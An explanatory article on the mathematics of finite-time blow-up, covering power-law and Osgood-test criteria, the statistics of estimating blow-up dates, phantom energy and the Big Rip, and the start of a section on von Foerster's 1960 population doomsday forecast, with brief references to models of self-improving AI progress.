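# Finite-time blow-up in the Big Rip and in self-reinforcing AI progress

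## How feedback can make growth infinite in finite time

Finite-time blow-up, also called a finite-time singularity, occurs in some mathematical models of growth when a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date, the blow-up date t*. The quantity's graph climbs towards a vertical line at t* and never crosses it. The usual cause is feedback, in which a larger quantity grows faster. If the speed of growth rises more than in proportion to the quantity's size, the quantity can become infinite in a finite time.

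Models with this property appear in fields that otherwise have little in common. Cosmologists use one to describe the Big Rip, in which phantom energy, a hypothetical form of dark energy, would tear the universe apart. Other models describe world population or a hillside about to collapse, and a growing literature applies the same equations to AI systems that help build better AI systems. Hardly anyone who uses the equations for populations or AI expects a real infinity. Researchers disagree about how long the equations can keep fitting the data and how seriously to take the blow-up date they predict.

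### The power law

Take any quantity A that feeds its own growth: a population, say, or the efficiency of a piece of software. Its growth rate g is its proportional rate of increase, (dA/dt)/A. In exponential growth g is constant. The simplest equation that lets it vary is a power law:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

Here k is a positive constant, and ε, the excess exponent, measures how far the feedback departs from strict proportion. When ε is zero, doubling A doubles its speed and leaves the growth rate alone. When ε is 0.1, doubling A multiplies the speed by about 2.14, so the growth rate goes up by 7%. When ε is −0.1, each doubling takes about 7% off the growth rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of the mathematics of self-improving AI, notes that economists like this form because one parameter covers so many kinds of growth. (Ord writes the whole exponent as r,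 so Ord's r is 1 + ε.)

To solve the equation, move the powers of A to one side and integrate from today's value, A0. The result is

A(t) = A0 (1 − εg0t)^(−1/ε)

where g0 = kA0^ε is today's growth rate. Everything depends on the bracket. If ε is negative, the bracket gets larger with time and A grows roughly as a power of t: in a straight line when ε = −1, as t² when ε = −1/2, as t^10 when ε = −0.1. Such growth never ends, but its proportional rate dwindles towards zero. As ε approaches zero from either side, the formula turns into the ordinary exponential, A0e^(g0t). If ε is positive, the bracket shrinks, reaches zero at t* = 1/(εg0), and takes A to infinity there. Measured back from that date the solution is A = C/(t* − t)^q, with q = 1/ε, and this is hyperbolic growth. Zero is therefore the critical value of ε, the one that separates blow-up from growth that stays finite at every date.

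The growth rate behaves more simply than A does. Since g = kA^ε, differentiating gives

dg/dt = εg²

which is the same as a statement about the reciprocal: 1/g falls by ε every year, in a straight line. It starts at 1/g0 and reaches zero after 1/(εg0) years. Put another way, the time left equals today's growth rate divided by the speed at which that growth rate is increasing. With g0 = 0.5 a year and ε = 0.1, the reciprocal starts at 2.0, loses 0.1 a year, and runs out in 20 years.

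Infinitely many doublings can fit into those 20 years because each takes 6.7% less time than the one before it. The first takes 1.34 years, and the doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to 20 years.

The blow-up date is the same whether progress is measured by A or by any positive power of A, although the value of ε depends on the measure. For example, measuring progress by B = A² doubles the growth rate and halves the excess exponent, so the product εg0 and the blow-up date stay the same.

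### The integral test, and fast growth that never blows up

The power law is one assumption among many. Suppose only that dA/dt = f(A), where f is some positive function. To gain a further small amount dA, the quantity needs a time dA/f(A). Adding up those times over the whole climb gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If the integral is finite, its value is the time to blow-up, and if it diverges, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states this as an if-and-only-if theorem, provided that f is positive from A0 upwards and is never infinitely steep. The criterion is named after Osgood, who introduced it, and *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) extends it to equations with noise. For the power law, the integral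 equals 1/(εg0) when ε is positive and diverges otherwise.

If A always grows at least as fast as a power law with positive ε, it must blow up no later than that power law would. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies this bound to AI capability.

Under the power law, any growth that beats the exponential blows up. That is a peculiarity of the power law. Consider

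dA/dt = kA log A

The growth rate is now k log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. This is called super-exponential growth. But A does not become infinite in finite time, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which goes to infinity as A does. If x = log A, then dx/dt = kx, so log A grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential, A0 raised to the power e^(kt).

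Growth can be fast even without a blow-up date. If we choose units so that A0 is e (about 2.72) and set k = 0.5, today's growth rate is 0.5 a year, and the double exponential grows 1,000-fold in 4.1 years. A power law with the same starting rate and ε = 0.2 becomes infinite after ten years, but it takes 7.5 years to grow 1,000-fold. It overtakes the double exponential only in the last thousandth of a second before its blow-up date.

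Ord explains how narrow the gap is between exponential growth and blow-up, at least for equations of this type. Multiplying A log A by log log A gives a triple exponential, which still does not blow up, and the same is true however many further logarithms are added in this way. But if the last factor is raised to any power above one, the integral converges and A becomes infinite in finite time. For example, dA/dt = A(log A)² blows up, and A grows faster than every hyperbola as it does so. With dA/dt = e^A, growth is slower than every hyperbola right up to the blow-up, but A still reaches infinity in finite time.

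Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, made the classic argument against trusting borderline cases such as this narrow gap. He was criticizing economic models in which output is exactly proportional to capital, so that investment keeps an economy growing exponentially. In the notation above, those models need ε = 0. If ε is slightly below zero, growth peters out, and if it is slightly above, the economy becomes infinitely rich on a calculable date. Solow concluded that a theory that works only at a single value of a parameter is a poor theory. Ord, writing about a different application, answers that the need for an exact value comes largely from assuming a power law. If each of A researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because each benefits weakly from the others' work, then their total contribution is proportional to A log A, with no fine-tuning of an exponent. Ord concedes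 that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would easily push a system out of the gap. Both points seem right. Solow's argument is decisive against any theory that needs ε to be exactly zero, but it doesn't show that real feedback follows a power law.

A growth rate can keep rising without the measure becoming infinite in finite time. If a measure grows at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, its growth rate is climbing by equal steps. This gives A = e^(0.05t²), as Ord points out, and that curve has no vertical asymptote. Under the power law, blow-up requires the reciprocal of the growth rate to fall by equal steps. Growth rates of 10%, 12.5%, 16.7%, 25% and 50% in successive months would fit that pattern, because their reciprocals are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The reciprocal would reach zero the next month, and the measure would become infinite.

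Even a perfect fit to the data can't establish whether growth will blow up, because the integral runs to infinity and its convergence depends on f at levels no one has yet observed. A system can follow a hyperbola over a millionfold range, then slow to an exponential and never blow up. Another can look sub-exponential for centuries and blow up later. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range are evidence about blow-up but can never confirm it or rule it out. Any blow-up date calculated from a fitted exponent assumes that the power law continues to hold beyond the observed range.

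A fixed delay in the feedback rules out blow-up, which is the basis of Ord's argument about the time one AI system takes to produce the next. Solutions can still blow up when the delay is spread over the whole past, as in the systems Ichida studies, where growth responds to a fading memory that gives the most recent moments the most weight. In one example, the speed of growth is the remembered level raised to a power greater than one.

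### How far the date moves

Because ε is in the denominator of t* = 1/(εg0), a small change in ε can change the blow-up date greatly when ε is near its critical value of zero. For a quantity that now grows at g0 = 0.5 a year, the table gives the blow-up date for several values of ε and the time needed to grow 1,000-fold, which is (1 − 1000^(−ε))/(εg0).

| Excess exponent ε | Years to blow-up | Years to 1,000-fold growth |
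|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 11.7 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 12.9 |
| 0 | never | 13.8 |
| −0.05 | never | 16.5 |

As ε falls from 0.20 to 0, the blow-up date goes from ten years to never. The milestone date moves by a little over six years and changes smoothly through the critical value. Raising ε from 0.02 to 0.03 makes the blow-up 33 years earlier and the milestone five months earlier.

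The date of a finite milestone is less sensitive to ε because it depends only on growth up to that milestone, and growth with a small ε stays close to exponential for a while. The approximation is good as long as ε times the natural logarithm of the milestone is small. For 1,000-fold growth that logarithm is 6.9, so an ε of 0.05 or less changes the time needed by at most 15%. For trillion-fold growth it is 27.6, and lowering ε from 0.20 to 0, the same range as before, moves the date from 10 years away to 55, so the dates of remote milestones are sensitive to ε in much the same way as the date of infinite growth.

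Solow worked out a gentler example by hand. An economy invests a tenth of its output and starts with capital worth about one year's output. Capital has slightly increasing returns, with an excess exponent of 0.05, so 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output. Solow thought returns this weak "might even be empirically undetectable", yet the economy reaches infinite output in about 200 years. Solow also considered delaying this for a million years, which would require an excess exponent of 0.00001, too small for any economic statistics to distinguish from zero.

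When ε is small, the blow-up date is very sensitive to its value, and ε is also hard to measure. If two quantities start at the same size and a growth rate of 0.5 a year, one with ε = 0.10 and the other with ε = 0, their sizes differ by 1.3% after one year and 5.5% after two. The one with ε = 0.10 becomes infinite 18 years later. Noise in the data, or disagreement about how to measure the quantity, can easily hide a gap of 5%. Ord argues that AI's behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences, and that the available measurements of machine intelligence are rough.

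### The statistics of a reciprocal

A forecaster has to estimate ε. One way is to plot the logarithm of dA/dt against the logarithm of A and take the slope, which is 1 + ε. Jafari and colleagues propose this as a test on logged data about AI systems. Suppose the estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, the error is normally distributed, and g0 is known to be 0.5 a year. The 95% interval for ε is then 0.002 to 0.198, which gives an interval of about 10 to 1,000 years for the time to blow-up. The corresponding interval for the time to 1,000-fold growth is 7.5 to 13.7 years. If the normal curve is treated as a probability distribution for ε, there is also a 2% chance that ε is zero or negative and blow-up never comes.

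Such a forecast has no average date. In *Ratios*, a guide for experimenters who divide one noisy measurement by another, Franz (2007) explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has neither a mean nor a variance. Values of ε close to zero are improbable, but they put the date so far off that their contribution to the average does not converge.

Ruling out negative values does not make the mean finite. If the probability that a positive variable X lies below a small number t shrinks like t^α, the mean of 1/X is finite only when α is greater than one (Vila, Nakano and Castro, 2026, *Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments*). A normal curve cut off at zero still has some height at the cut, so its α is exactly one and the mean is infinite. In the example above, each time we include values ten times closer to zero, the average date increases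 by about five years, without limit. The quantiles are still finite, with a median date of 20 years and half the probability between 15 and 30 years.

The delta method, the standard shortcut for error bars, fails as well. It approximates the curve 1/ε by a straight line at the estimated value, which here gives 20 years plus or minus 19.6, an interval from about five months to 40 years. The lower end would require an ε of about 5, a hundred standard errors from the estimate, while the upper end leaves out 50 or 100 years, dates that fit the data well. Astronomers met this problem long ago, because a star's distance is the reciprocal of its parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. *The Curious Problem of the Normal Inverse Mean* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and Datta, 2024) describes how a symmetrical error in a small parallax becomes a lopsided, long-tailed error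 in distance, and calls the delta-method interval unreliable. According to earlier work it cites, serious problems begin when the error is about 20% of the parallax, and the error in ε in the example is 50%.

Fieller published an alternative in 1940 for ratios of two means. When g0 is known, the method reduces to finding the interval for ε and collecting every blow-up date that some value in it would produce. These dates have an upper limit only if the whole interval lies above zero. In the example, the estimate is exactly two standard errors above zero, just over the threshold of 1.96, and the upper limit is 1,000 years. If the standard error were 0.06 instead of 0.05, the interval for the date would start at nine years and have no upper limit, and it would include the possibility that blow-up never happens.

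Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models*, proved that for a broad class of problems, no confidence interval can have both a guaranteed positive chance of covering the truth and a finite expected length. The version of the theorem in Moss (2019), *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model*, shows why estimating a blow-up date belongs to this class. As ε shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001 and so on, the data become indistinguishable from data generated with ε equal to zero, while the blow-up date recedes without limit. A method that has to be right 95% of the time for every one of these values must sometimes return a set of dates with no upper end. Knowing that ε is positive would not help, because the argument uses only positive values. A theoretical reason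 to think that ε exceeds some definite positive number would help, because it would rule out values arbitrarily close to zero.

*Unbiased estimation in one-parameter exponential families* (2025) covers cases where the mean of a normal variable is known to be positive, and an estimator of its reciprocal can then be correct on average. This removes the bias from the point estimate, but the confidence set is still unbounded.

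These results affect which forecasts reach the public, because a researcher has a date to announce only if ε is clearly above zero. Tsao (1998) found that when such intervals are used only if they turn out finite, their minimum chance of covering the true value drops to zero under some conditions. Published doomsday dates with reasonable error bars may have been selected in this way.

### Where the model has to fail

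Populations and factory output cannot be infinite, so a model in which either blows up on a certain date must be wrong by that date at the latest. Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions expects the infinity to arrive, and compares the situation to physics, where a singularity in the equations often marks the point at which some neglected effect must take over. Exponential models also fail eventually, because every exponential in nature meets a limit, but they don't set a latest possible date for that failure. Some measures can become infinite, such as the average time between a machine's failures, which does so when the machine stops failing.

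The growth law may fail well before t*. With g0 = 0.5 and ε = 0.10, A has grown about 1,000-fold 10 years into the 20 before blow-up, and a millionfold after 15. A ceiling at a million times today's level would therefore stop the law five years early. The gap is much larger near the critical value. With ε = 0.02, the blow-up date is 100 years away, but by year 90 A would already have grown by a factor of 10^50, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Growth will end long before then, so the blow-up date has almost no bearing on what will happen. With ε this small, the date is also almost impossible to estimate.

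A blow-up date can be wrong in two separate ways. In the first, the power law is correct but the estimate of ε is wrong. More and better data will reduce this error, though the precision required keeps rising as ε approaches zero. *Seeing into the Future* lists it as a standard result that uncertainty about parameters adds little to forecast errors in a stable, unchanging system. Blow-up dates are an exception because they depend on the reciprocal of ε, which may be close to zero.

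The other way is a regime change, in which the system stops following the law. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, find that such breaks are the usual cause of failed economic forecasts, and that a somewhat wrong model seldom causes failure by itself. More data from before the break cannot help, and may do harm by making the old law look secure.

The two errors can affect the same forecast quite differently. Suppose that A follows the power law with ε = 0.10 for five years, and that an analyst measures ε without error and predicts that A will become infinite in year 20. In year five a bottleneck freezes the growth rate at the level it has reached, 0.67 a year, and growth is exponential from then on. A now never becomes infinite, and in year 20 it is about 390,000 times its starting value. The analyst's forecast of 1,000-fold growth in year 10,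 however, comes true in year 11. If the bottleneck had instead stopped growth at 100 times the starting value, that forecast would have failed too.

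## Phantom energy and the Big Rip

Cosmologists measure the size of the universe by its scale factor, a, which is 1 today and was 0.5 when the distances between remote galaxies were half what they are now. The Hubble rate, H, is the fractional growth rate of a. Its present value, H0, is about 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, so a galaxy recedes at about 70 kilometres per second for each megaparsec (3.26 million light-years) of its distance from us. This is equivalent to a growth rate of about 7.2% per billion years.

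According to general relativity, H² is proportional to the total energy density of the universe if space has no overall curvature. This relation is called the Friedmann equation. The density of matter falls as 1/a³ as space expands, and gravity would steadily slow the expansion of a universe that held only matter. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of our universe is speeding up. Whatever causes this is called dark energy, and it makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe today.

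The long-run behaviour of dark energy depends on its equation of state, w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. An ordinary gas loses energy as it expands because its pressure does work on the surroundings, but dark energy has negative pressure, so it gains energy. If w is exactly −1, the gain is just enough to keep the density constant as space expands. Dark energy of this kind is a cosmological constant, written Λ, and is part of the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM (CDM stands for cold dark matter). If w is above −1, the density falls as space expands. Phantom energy has w below −1, so it gains more energy than is needed to keep its density constant, and the density rises. The higher density makes space expand faster, which raises the density more quickly still.

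### The time left before a Big Rip

Caldwell, Kamionkowski and Weinberg (2003), in *Phantom Energy*, worked out where this feedback leads. They started from the Friedmann equation for matter plus dark energy with a constant w:

H² = H0² [Ωm/a³ + (1 − Ωm) a^(−3(1+w))]

Here Ωm, about 0.3, is matter's share of today's energy density. When w is below −1 the matter term shrinks and the dark energy term grows, so they dropped the matter. Taking the square root, and remembering that H is (da/dt)/a, gives

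da/dt = H0 √(1 − Ωm) a^(1 + (3/2)|1+w|)

This is the power law of the previous section, with ε = (3/2)|1+w|. The Hubble rate therefore obeys

dH/dt = (3/2)|1+w| H²

and its reciprocal falls in a straight line. The scale factor becomes infinite, in what Caldwell and colleagues call a Big Rip, after a time

t* − t0 = (2/3) / (|1+w| H0 √(1 − Ωm))

where t0 is today.

Forecasters of population or AI growth have to estimate ε by fitting a growth curve, but in cosmology it follows from general relativity once w is known. The borderline case is also less suspect here than in Solow's growth models, which needed an exponent to be exactly zero for no particular reason, because a cosmological constant has w = −1 by definition. However, Caldwell and colleagues note that the constant is 120 orders of magnitude smaller than expected from quantum gravity.

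The table uses H0 = 70 and Ωm = 0.3. The last column gives the time for cosmic distances to grow 1,000-fold under the same equation.

| w | ε | Billions of years to the Big Rip | Billions of years to 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.75 | 22 | 22 |
| −1.1 | 0.15 | 111 | 72 |
| −1.03 | 0.045 | 371 | 99 |
| −1.01 | 0.015 | 1,113 | 110 |
| −1 | 0 | never | 115 |

Leaving matter out of the calculation has little effect on the estimated time of the rip. Including it makes the rip come about 0.6 billion years earlier at w = −1.5 and about a billion years earlier near w = −1. The value of H0 has only a slightly larger effect. *Study of the cosmological tensions and DESI-DR2* (Dahmani, El Bojaddaini and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements that have disagreed for years, 67.4 km/s/Mpc from the oldest light in the universe and 73.0 km/s/Mpc from the Hubble Space Telescope. Switching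 between them changes the time until the rip by 8%. That time depends much more on w, and triples when w changes from −1.03 to −1.01.

*Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figure for a constant w, −0.981 with an error of about 0.02, which does not differ significantly from −1. It combines six years of the survey's data on the shapes and positions of galaxies with data from supernovae, galaxy clusters, other galaxy surveys and the cosmic microwave background, the light left over from the early universe. The central value gives no rip. If w is two standard errors lower, at −1.02, the rip is about 530 billion years away. The 95% interval for the date therefore starts at about 530 billion years, has no upper end and includes "never". Fieller's method gives this kind of interval for any ratio whose denominator might be zero.

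With less data, the dates were far less certain. From galaxy shapes and positions alone, Abbott and colleagues get w = −1.12, with an error of 0.26 upwards and 0.20 downwards. Taken at face value, the central figure puts the rip 93 billion years away. A value of w one error lower puts it 35 billion years away, and a value one error higher means it never happens. The extra data cut the error in w about tenfold and left no date for the rip.

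These figures assume that w has never changed, which may be wrong. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee et al., 2026) finds that measurements of the microwave background disagree strongly with supernovae and galaxy surveys if w is constant, but disagree less if w can vary.

### From galaxy clusters to atoms

Phantom energy would destroy everything in the universe before the scale factor became infinite. In general relativity, the source of gravity is the energy density plus three times the pressure. For dark energy that sum is negative, so dark energy repels. It is spread evenly through space, so every orbit contains some. A planet comes loose from its star roughly when the repulsion from the dark energy inside its orbit matches the star's pull. If w is −1 or higher, the repulsion inside a given orbit never increases, so a system that is bound today stays bound, but with phantom energy the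 repulsion increases without limit.

Caldwell and colleagues calculate that a system comes apart at a time

P √(2|1+3w|) / (6π|1+w|)

before the rip, where P is the period of a circular orbit at its edge. Neither H0 nor Ωm appears in the formula. At w = −1.5 the time is about 0.3 of a period, so the largest and slowest systems go first. Galaxy clusters break up about a billion years before the end, and the Milky Way about 60 million years before. The Earth leaves the Sun with three months to go and explodes with 30 minutes to go. Atoms last until the final 10^−19 seconds, and their nuclei go after them. With w closer to −1 the rip is later but the destruction is more drawn out: at w = −1.03 the formula gives 3.6 periods, so the Earth would leave the Sun 3.6 years before the end.

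The horizon shrinks at the same time, because galaxies that recede fast enough can no longer send light to one another. When the Milky Way is torn apart in the w = −1.5 case, an observer in it could still see about 70 megaparsecs, far enough to watch the same thing happen to other galaxies. Because light from those galaxies takes time to arrive, the observer would see the Milky Way torn apart first.

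All of this happens at finite densities. When the Milky Way breaks up, H is about 310 times its present value and cosmic distances have grown about 2,700-fold. Caldwell and colleagues think that new physics, perhaps spontaneous particle production or quantum-gravity effects, may well take effect before the infinity, but probably after the whole sequence is over. A population model is no longer interesting once something stops it short of infinity, but the Big Rip would still have destroyed every structure in the universe even if the scale factor a never became infinite.

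They also saw an argument for a Big Rip, because it could explain why people live so near the time when dark energy took over from matter. In a universe that lasts forever, this looks like a strange coincidence. If a rip soon follows that changeover, galaxies exist only for a short period around it, and observers could hardly live at any other time. The argument was stronger in 2003, when w = −1.5 seemed possible. If the rip is at least 500 billion years away, the time left is dozens of times the universe's present age of 13.8 billion years, and living so near the changeover again looks like a coincidence.

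### Milder endings

If w stays fixed below −1, a Big Rip is certain. If w changes over time, H can keep rising without becoming infinite in a finite time. Cosmologists have named several such endings.

The Little Rip is the best known. Dahmani and colleagues use its standard form, in which the pressure is

p = −ρ − β√ρ

where ρ is the density of dark energy and β is a small positive constant. The square root of the density then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of a, and so does H once matter is negligible. Since da/dt is a times H, the speed of expansion is roughly proportional to a log a. That is the borderline law of the previous section, and its solution is a double exponential. H itself grows exponentially, passes every finite level and is never infinite at any date. Every bound system eventually comes apart, the Earth's orbit and atoms included, but there is no final moment.

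Artola, Lazkoz and Salzano (2025) sort such endings by how H and its rate of change behave in *A Spectrum of Cosmological Rips and Their Observational Signatures*. In the Little Sibling of the Big Rip, H rises forever, but its rate of change stays finite. In the simplest version, H grows linearly with time and a grows as the exponential of t². In the Pseudo-Rip, w stays below −1 but approaches −1 so quickly that H levels off. Expansion becomes nearly exponential, and phantom energy breaks up loosely bound systems, but those bound tightly enough survive forever.

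Even if w tends to −1, the scale factor can become infinite in a finite time, depending on how fast w approaches −1. In one branch of the model that Artola and colleagues study, w always tends to −1, and H grows in the far future as a power of ln a. By the integral test of the previous section, an exponent of one gives a Little Rip, an exponent of one half gives the Little Sibling, and any exponent above one makes the scale factor infinite in a finite time. Cosmologists call a finite-time singularity at which w tends to −1 a Grand Rip.

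Observations can't yet distinguish between these futures. Artola and colleagues fitted their model to supernovae, the microwave background and recent galaxy surveys. Every version was compatible with a plain cosmological constant, which the statistics weakly favoured. Dahmani and colleagues fitted the Little Rip to the microwave background alone and found a slightly positive β, on the phantom side. When they added the latest galaxy and supernova data, β became negative, which puts today's w above −1.

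### Evidence that dark energy is changing

Most of the recent interest in phantom energy comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping tens of millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. Astronomers know that distance, so they can use it as a ruler to measure how much the universe had expanded at different times. The results DESI published in 2025 are based on three years of observations and 14 million galaxies. According to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), the instrument has now recorded the spectra of 47 million galaxies and quasars.

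To look for change, cosmologists usually fit a straight line,

w = w0 + wa(1 − a)

where w0 is today's value and wa describes how w differed in the past, when a was smaller. A cosmological constant has w0 = −1 and wa = 0. The DESI team combined its distances with the microwave background and with one of three collections of supernovae, and the preference for a changing w came out at 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on the collection. (If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries.)

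Revisions to the supernova data have since brought those three figures closer together. Camilleri and colleagues report that a better calibration and an exact formula for dust lowered the highest from 4.2σ to about 3.2σ. Corrected masses for the supernovae's host galaxies raised the lowest from 2.8σ to 3.2σ and lowered the middle one from 3.8σ to 3.4σ. They also merge two of the collections into a sample of 2,884 supernovae and find w0 = −0.861 and wa = −0.60, a 3.3σ preference for dark energy that changes over time. A Bayesian comparison of the same models, which penalises the extra parameters, shows only weak support for change.

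Other combinations of data in 2026 give similar results. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports no significant preference from DESI's measurements alone, but a 2.8σ preference when the microwave background is added. Without the microwave background, the Dark Energy Survey gives 2.2σ alone and 2.3σ with DESI's distances, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026). In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses microwave data from the South Pole Telescope, the preference is below 3σ with two of the three supernova collections.

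In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether underestimated errors could explain the preference for changing dark energy. They let the size of the published errors vary and allowed the supernova collections to share errors, as they probably do because they share supernovae. The preference remained, at 3σ to 4σ. That is reassuring about the error bars, but the drop from 4.2σ to 3.2σ came from a change in the calibration of the measurements themselves. Camilleri and colleagues point out that this change moved the result from supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ. The full 1σ drop appeared only when the supernovae were combined with the other data.

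Experts disagree about the DESI result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it. The DESI team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but George Efstathiou of Cambridge says he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. In June 2027, the Euclid Collaboration plans to publish the data products needed for cosmology from the European space telescope Euclid (*Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*, 2026).

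### A phantom past and the future of w

If the straight-line fit is right, dark energy was phantom in the past and no longer is. With the values that Camilleri and colleagues found, w was below −1 until the universe reached 77% of its present size, about 3.5 billion years ago, and has been above −1 since. The density of dark energy rose until then and has been falling since. With the typical DESI values used in *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (Mishra, 2026), w crossed −1 somewhat earlier, when the universe was two-thirds of its present size.

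Mishra shows that phantom energy does not always lead to a rip, although some accounts treat any sign of it as a sign that one is coming. The time left is the integral of da/(aH) from today's scale factor to infinity, so the integral test applies again. If w stays below −1 by a fixed amount, the integral is finite and there is a rip. If w returns to −1 fast enough, the integral diverges and expansion becomes exponential. Only future values of w enter the integral, so past values matter only as a guide to what w may do next.

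The fitted line is a poor guide to the future of dark energy. Cosmologists chose it as a convenient summary of the past, and no theory requires w to follow it forever. If w did, it would rise further and further above −1, and dark energy would fade away.

The phantom phase may even be an artifact of fitting w with a straight line. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, point out that a line steep enough to match a rapid recent weakening of dark energy drops below −1 at early times, whether or not the early data require it. They compared the ordinary line with one cut off at −1, so that w could never be phantom. Both versions have two more free parameters than ΛCDM. The ordinary line lowered χ², a standard measure of how badly a model fits the data, by 17.2 relative to ΛCDM, and the cut-off line lowered it by 13.5. Most of the improvement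 therefore comes from the recent weakening, and models with no phantom phase fit within 2σ. They used the supernova collection before its downward revision, so the improvements would probably be smaller now.

Gialamas and colleagues also tried a physical model, in which dark energy is a field slowly rolling down a slope. The fit gave a 93.8% probability that the field's energy will become negative. The expansion could then stop and reverse, and the universe would collapse. The same data are thus compatible with both eternal expansion and collapse, and the predicted outcome depends mostly on the formula used to extrapolate w beyond the observed range.

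### Could a rip come soon?

If w is constant and close to −1, any rip is hundreds of billions of years away, but one could come sooner if w can change abruptly. In *Apocalypse When?*, Scherrer and Trivedi (2026) asked how soon a rip could come if dark energy had recently switched to a value of w far below −1. Cosmological observations cannot reveal a change that happened last century, because the light they use set out long before then, much of it billions of years ago. Scherrer and Trivedi conclude that these observations alone cannot rule out a Big Rip tomorrow.

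They don't think it is likely. The models that allow it are contrived. In one, a field rolls along a nearly flat surface until today and then meets a very steep slope. These models are still useful as examples of a regime change that the best available data could not reveal.

The orbits of the planets respond to dark energy as it is now. A rapidly growing repulsion would slowly weaken the Sun's hold on them, and the tightest limit on such a change comes from the orbit of Saturn. Scherrer and Trivedi took the formula for the rip time with dark energy as the only component,

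t* − t0 = 1 / (|1+w| √(6πGρ0))

where G is the gravitational constant and ρ0 the present density of dark energy. The limit from Saturn is not enough by itself, since a tiny density with an enormously negative w would satisfy it and could still blow up at any moment. They therefore assumed that the phantom energy is the same dark energy that astronomers already observe. Phantom energy only gets denser, so its density must be at least the measured 6 × 10^−30 grams per cubic centimetre. It follows that w can't be below about −400 million, and the rip is more than 30 years away.

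Without that assumption, there is no limit. A separate phantom component, with a density too low to notice today, could become dominant at any time. If it interacted even slightly with electromagnetic fields, laboratory measurements of the constants of nature would already constrain it, but those measurements would not constrain a component that acts only through gravity. Scherrer and Trivedi note that although a rip destroys the largest structures first, the first evidence of an imminent one would come from the Solar System, because light from the largest structures takes so long to arrive.

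### Objections to phantom energy

Physicists had doubts about phantom energy well before the data began to disfavour a constant w below −1. One objection is that it violates energy conditions, which are rules that ordinary matter obeys but that general relativity doesn't itself impose. The null energy condition requires density plus pressure to be at least zero, and a substance with positive density and w below −1 breaks it. Phantom energy also breaks the stricter dominant energy condition, which helps to rule out time machines and wormholes. Caldwell and colleagues replied that it is hard to see how phantom energy would produce either. They added that few theorists had expected a cosmological constant, so surprise is a weak reason to exclude a value of w that the observations allow.

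The more serious objection is instability. The simplest way to get w below −1 is a field with negative kinetic energy. Particles of such a field, known as ghosts, carry negative energy, so empty space could produce them together with ordinary particles without any net change in energy, and nothing would stop the process. Caldwell and colleagues pointed to theories, including supergravity, in which unusual energy terms arise naturally, and to models in which disturbances in phantom energy travel slower than light. The slower-than-light models counter the objection that phantom energy must send signals faster than light, but they do not by themselves show that empty space would be stable.

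Mishra instead replies that observers never measure w directly. They measure how fast the universe expanded, subtract the matter, assuming its density falls exactly as 1/a³, and call the remainder dark energy. A remainder that grows with time looks phantom, whatever produced it. If dark energy slowly turns into dark matter, for example, there was less dark matter in the past than the assumption implies. Observers then subtract too much at early times, so the remainder appears to grow even though no component of the universe has w below −1. Changes to the law of gravity can produce the same appearance.

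Mishra applies a similar argument to the null energy condition. If w for dark energy is −1.1 and dark energy is 70% of the total, the ratio of pressure to density for the whole universe is −0.77, well above −1. The universe as a whole can therefore satisfy the condition during a temporary phantom phase. If w stayed at −1.1 permanently, however, the universe would violate the condition once dark energy exceeded 91% of the total, because the ratio would then drop below −1.

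One of Mishra's worked examples is a braneworld, a theory in which the observable universe is a surface inside a space with an extra dimension and only gravity spreads beyond the surface. In one ghost-free version, this spreading makes the apparent density of dark energy rise, so w looks phantom. As matter thins out, H levels off, the apparent density stops rising, and expansion becomes exponential. If dark energy on the surface is instead a field that begins to roll late in cosmic history, w crosses −1 much as in the DESI fits, again with no sign of a rip. These models show how w could look phantom without unstable particles, but only temporarily. A Big Rip of the kind described in 2003 needs dark energy whose w stays below −1 permanently, and the stability objection still fully applies to a field with that property.

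## World population, world output and the doomsday date of 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates, and it becomes infinite on the date in the title. That date has now passed, so the forecast can be checked, unlike any date for a Big Rip.

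### The doomsday equation

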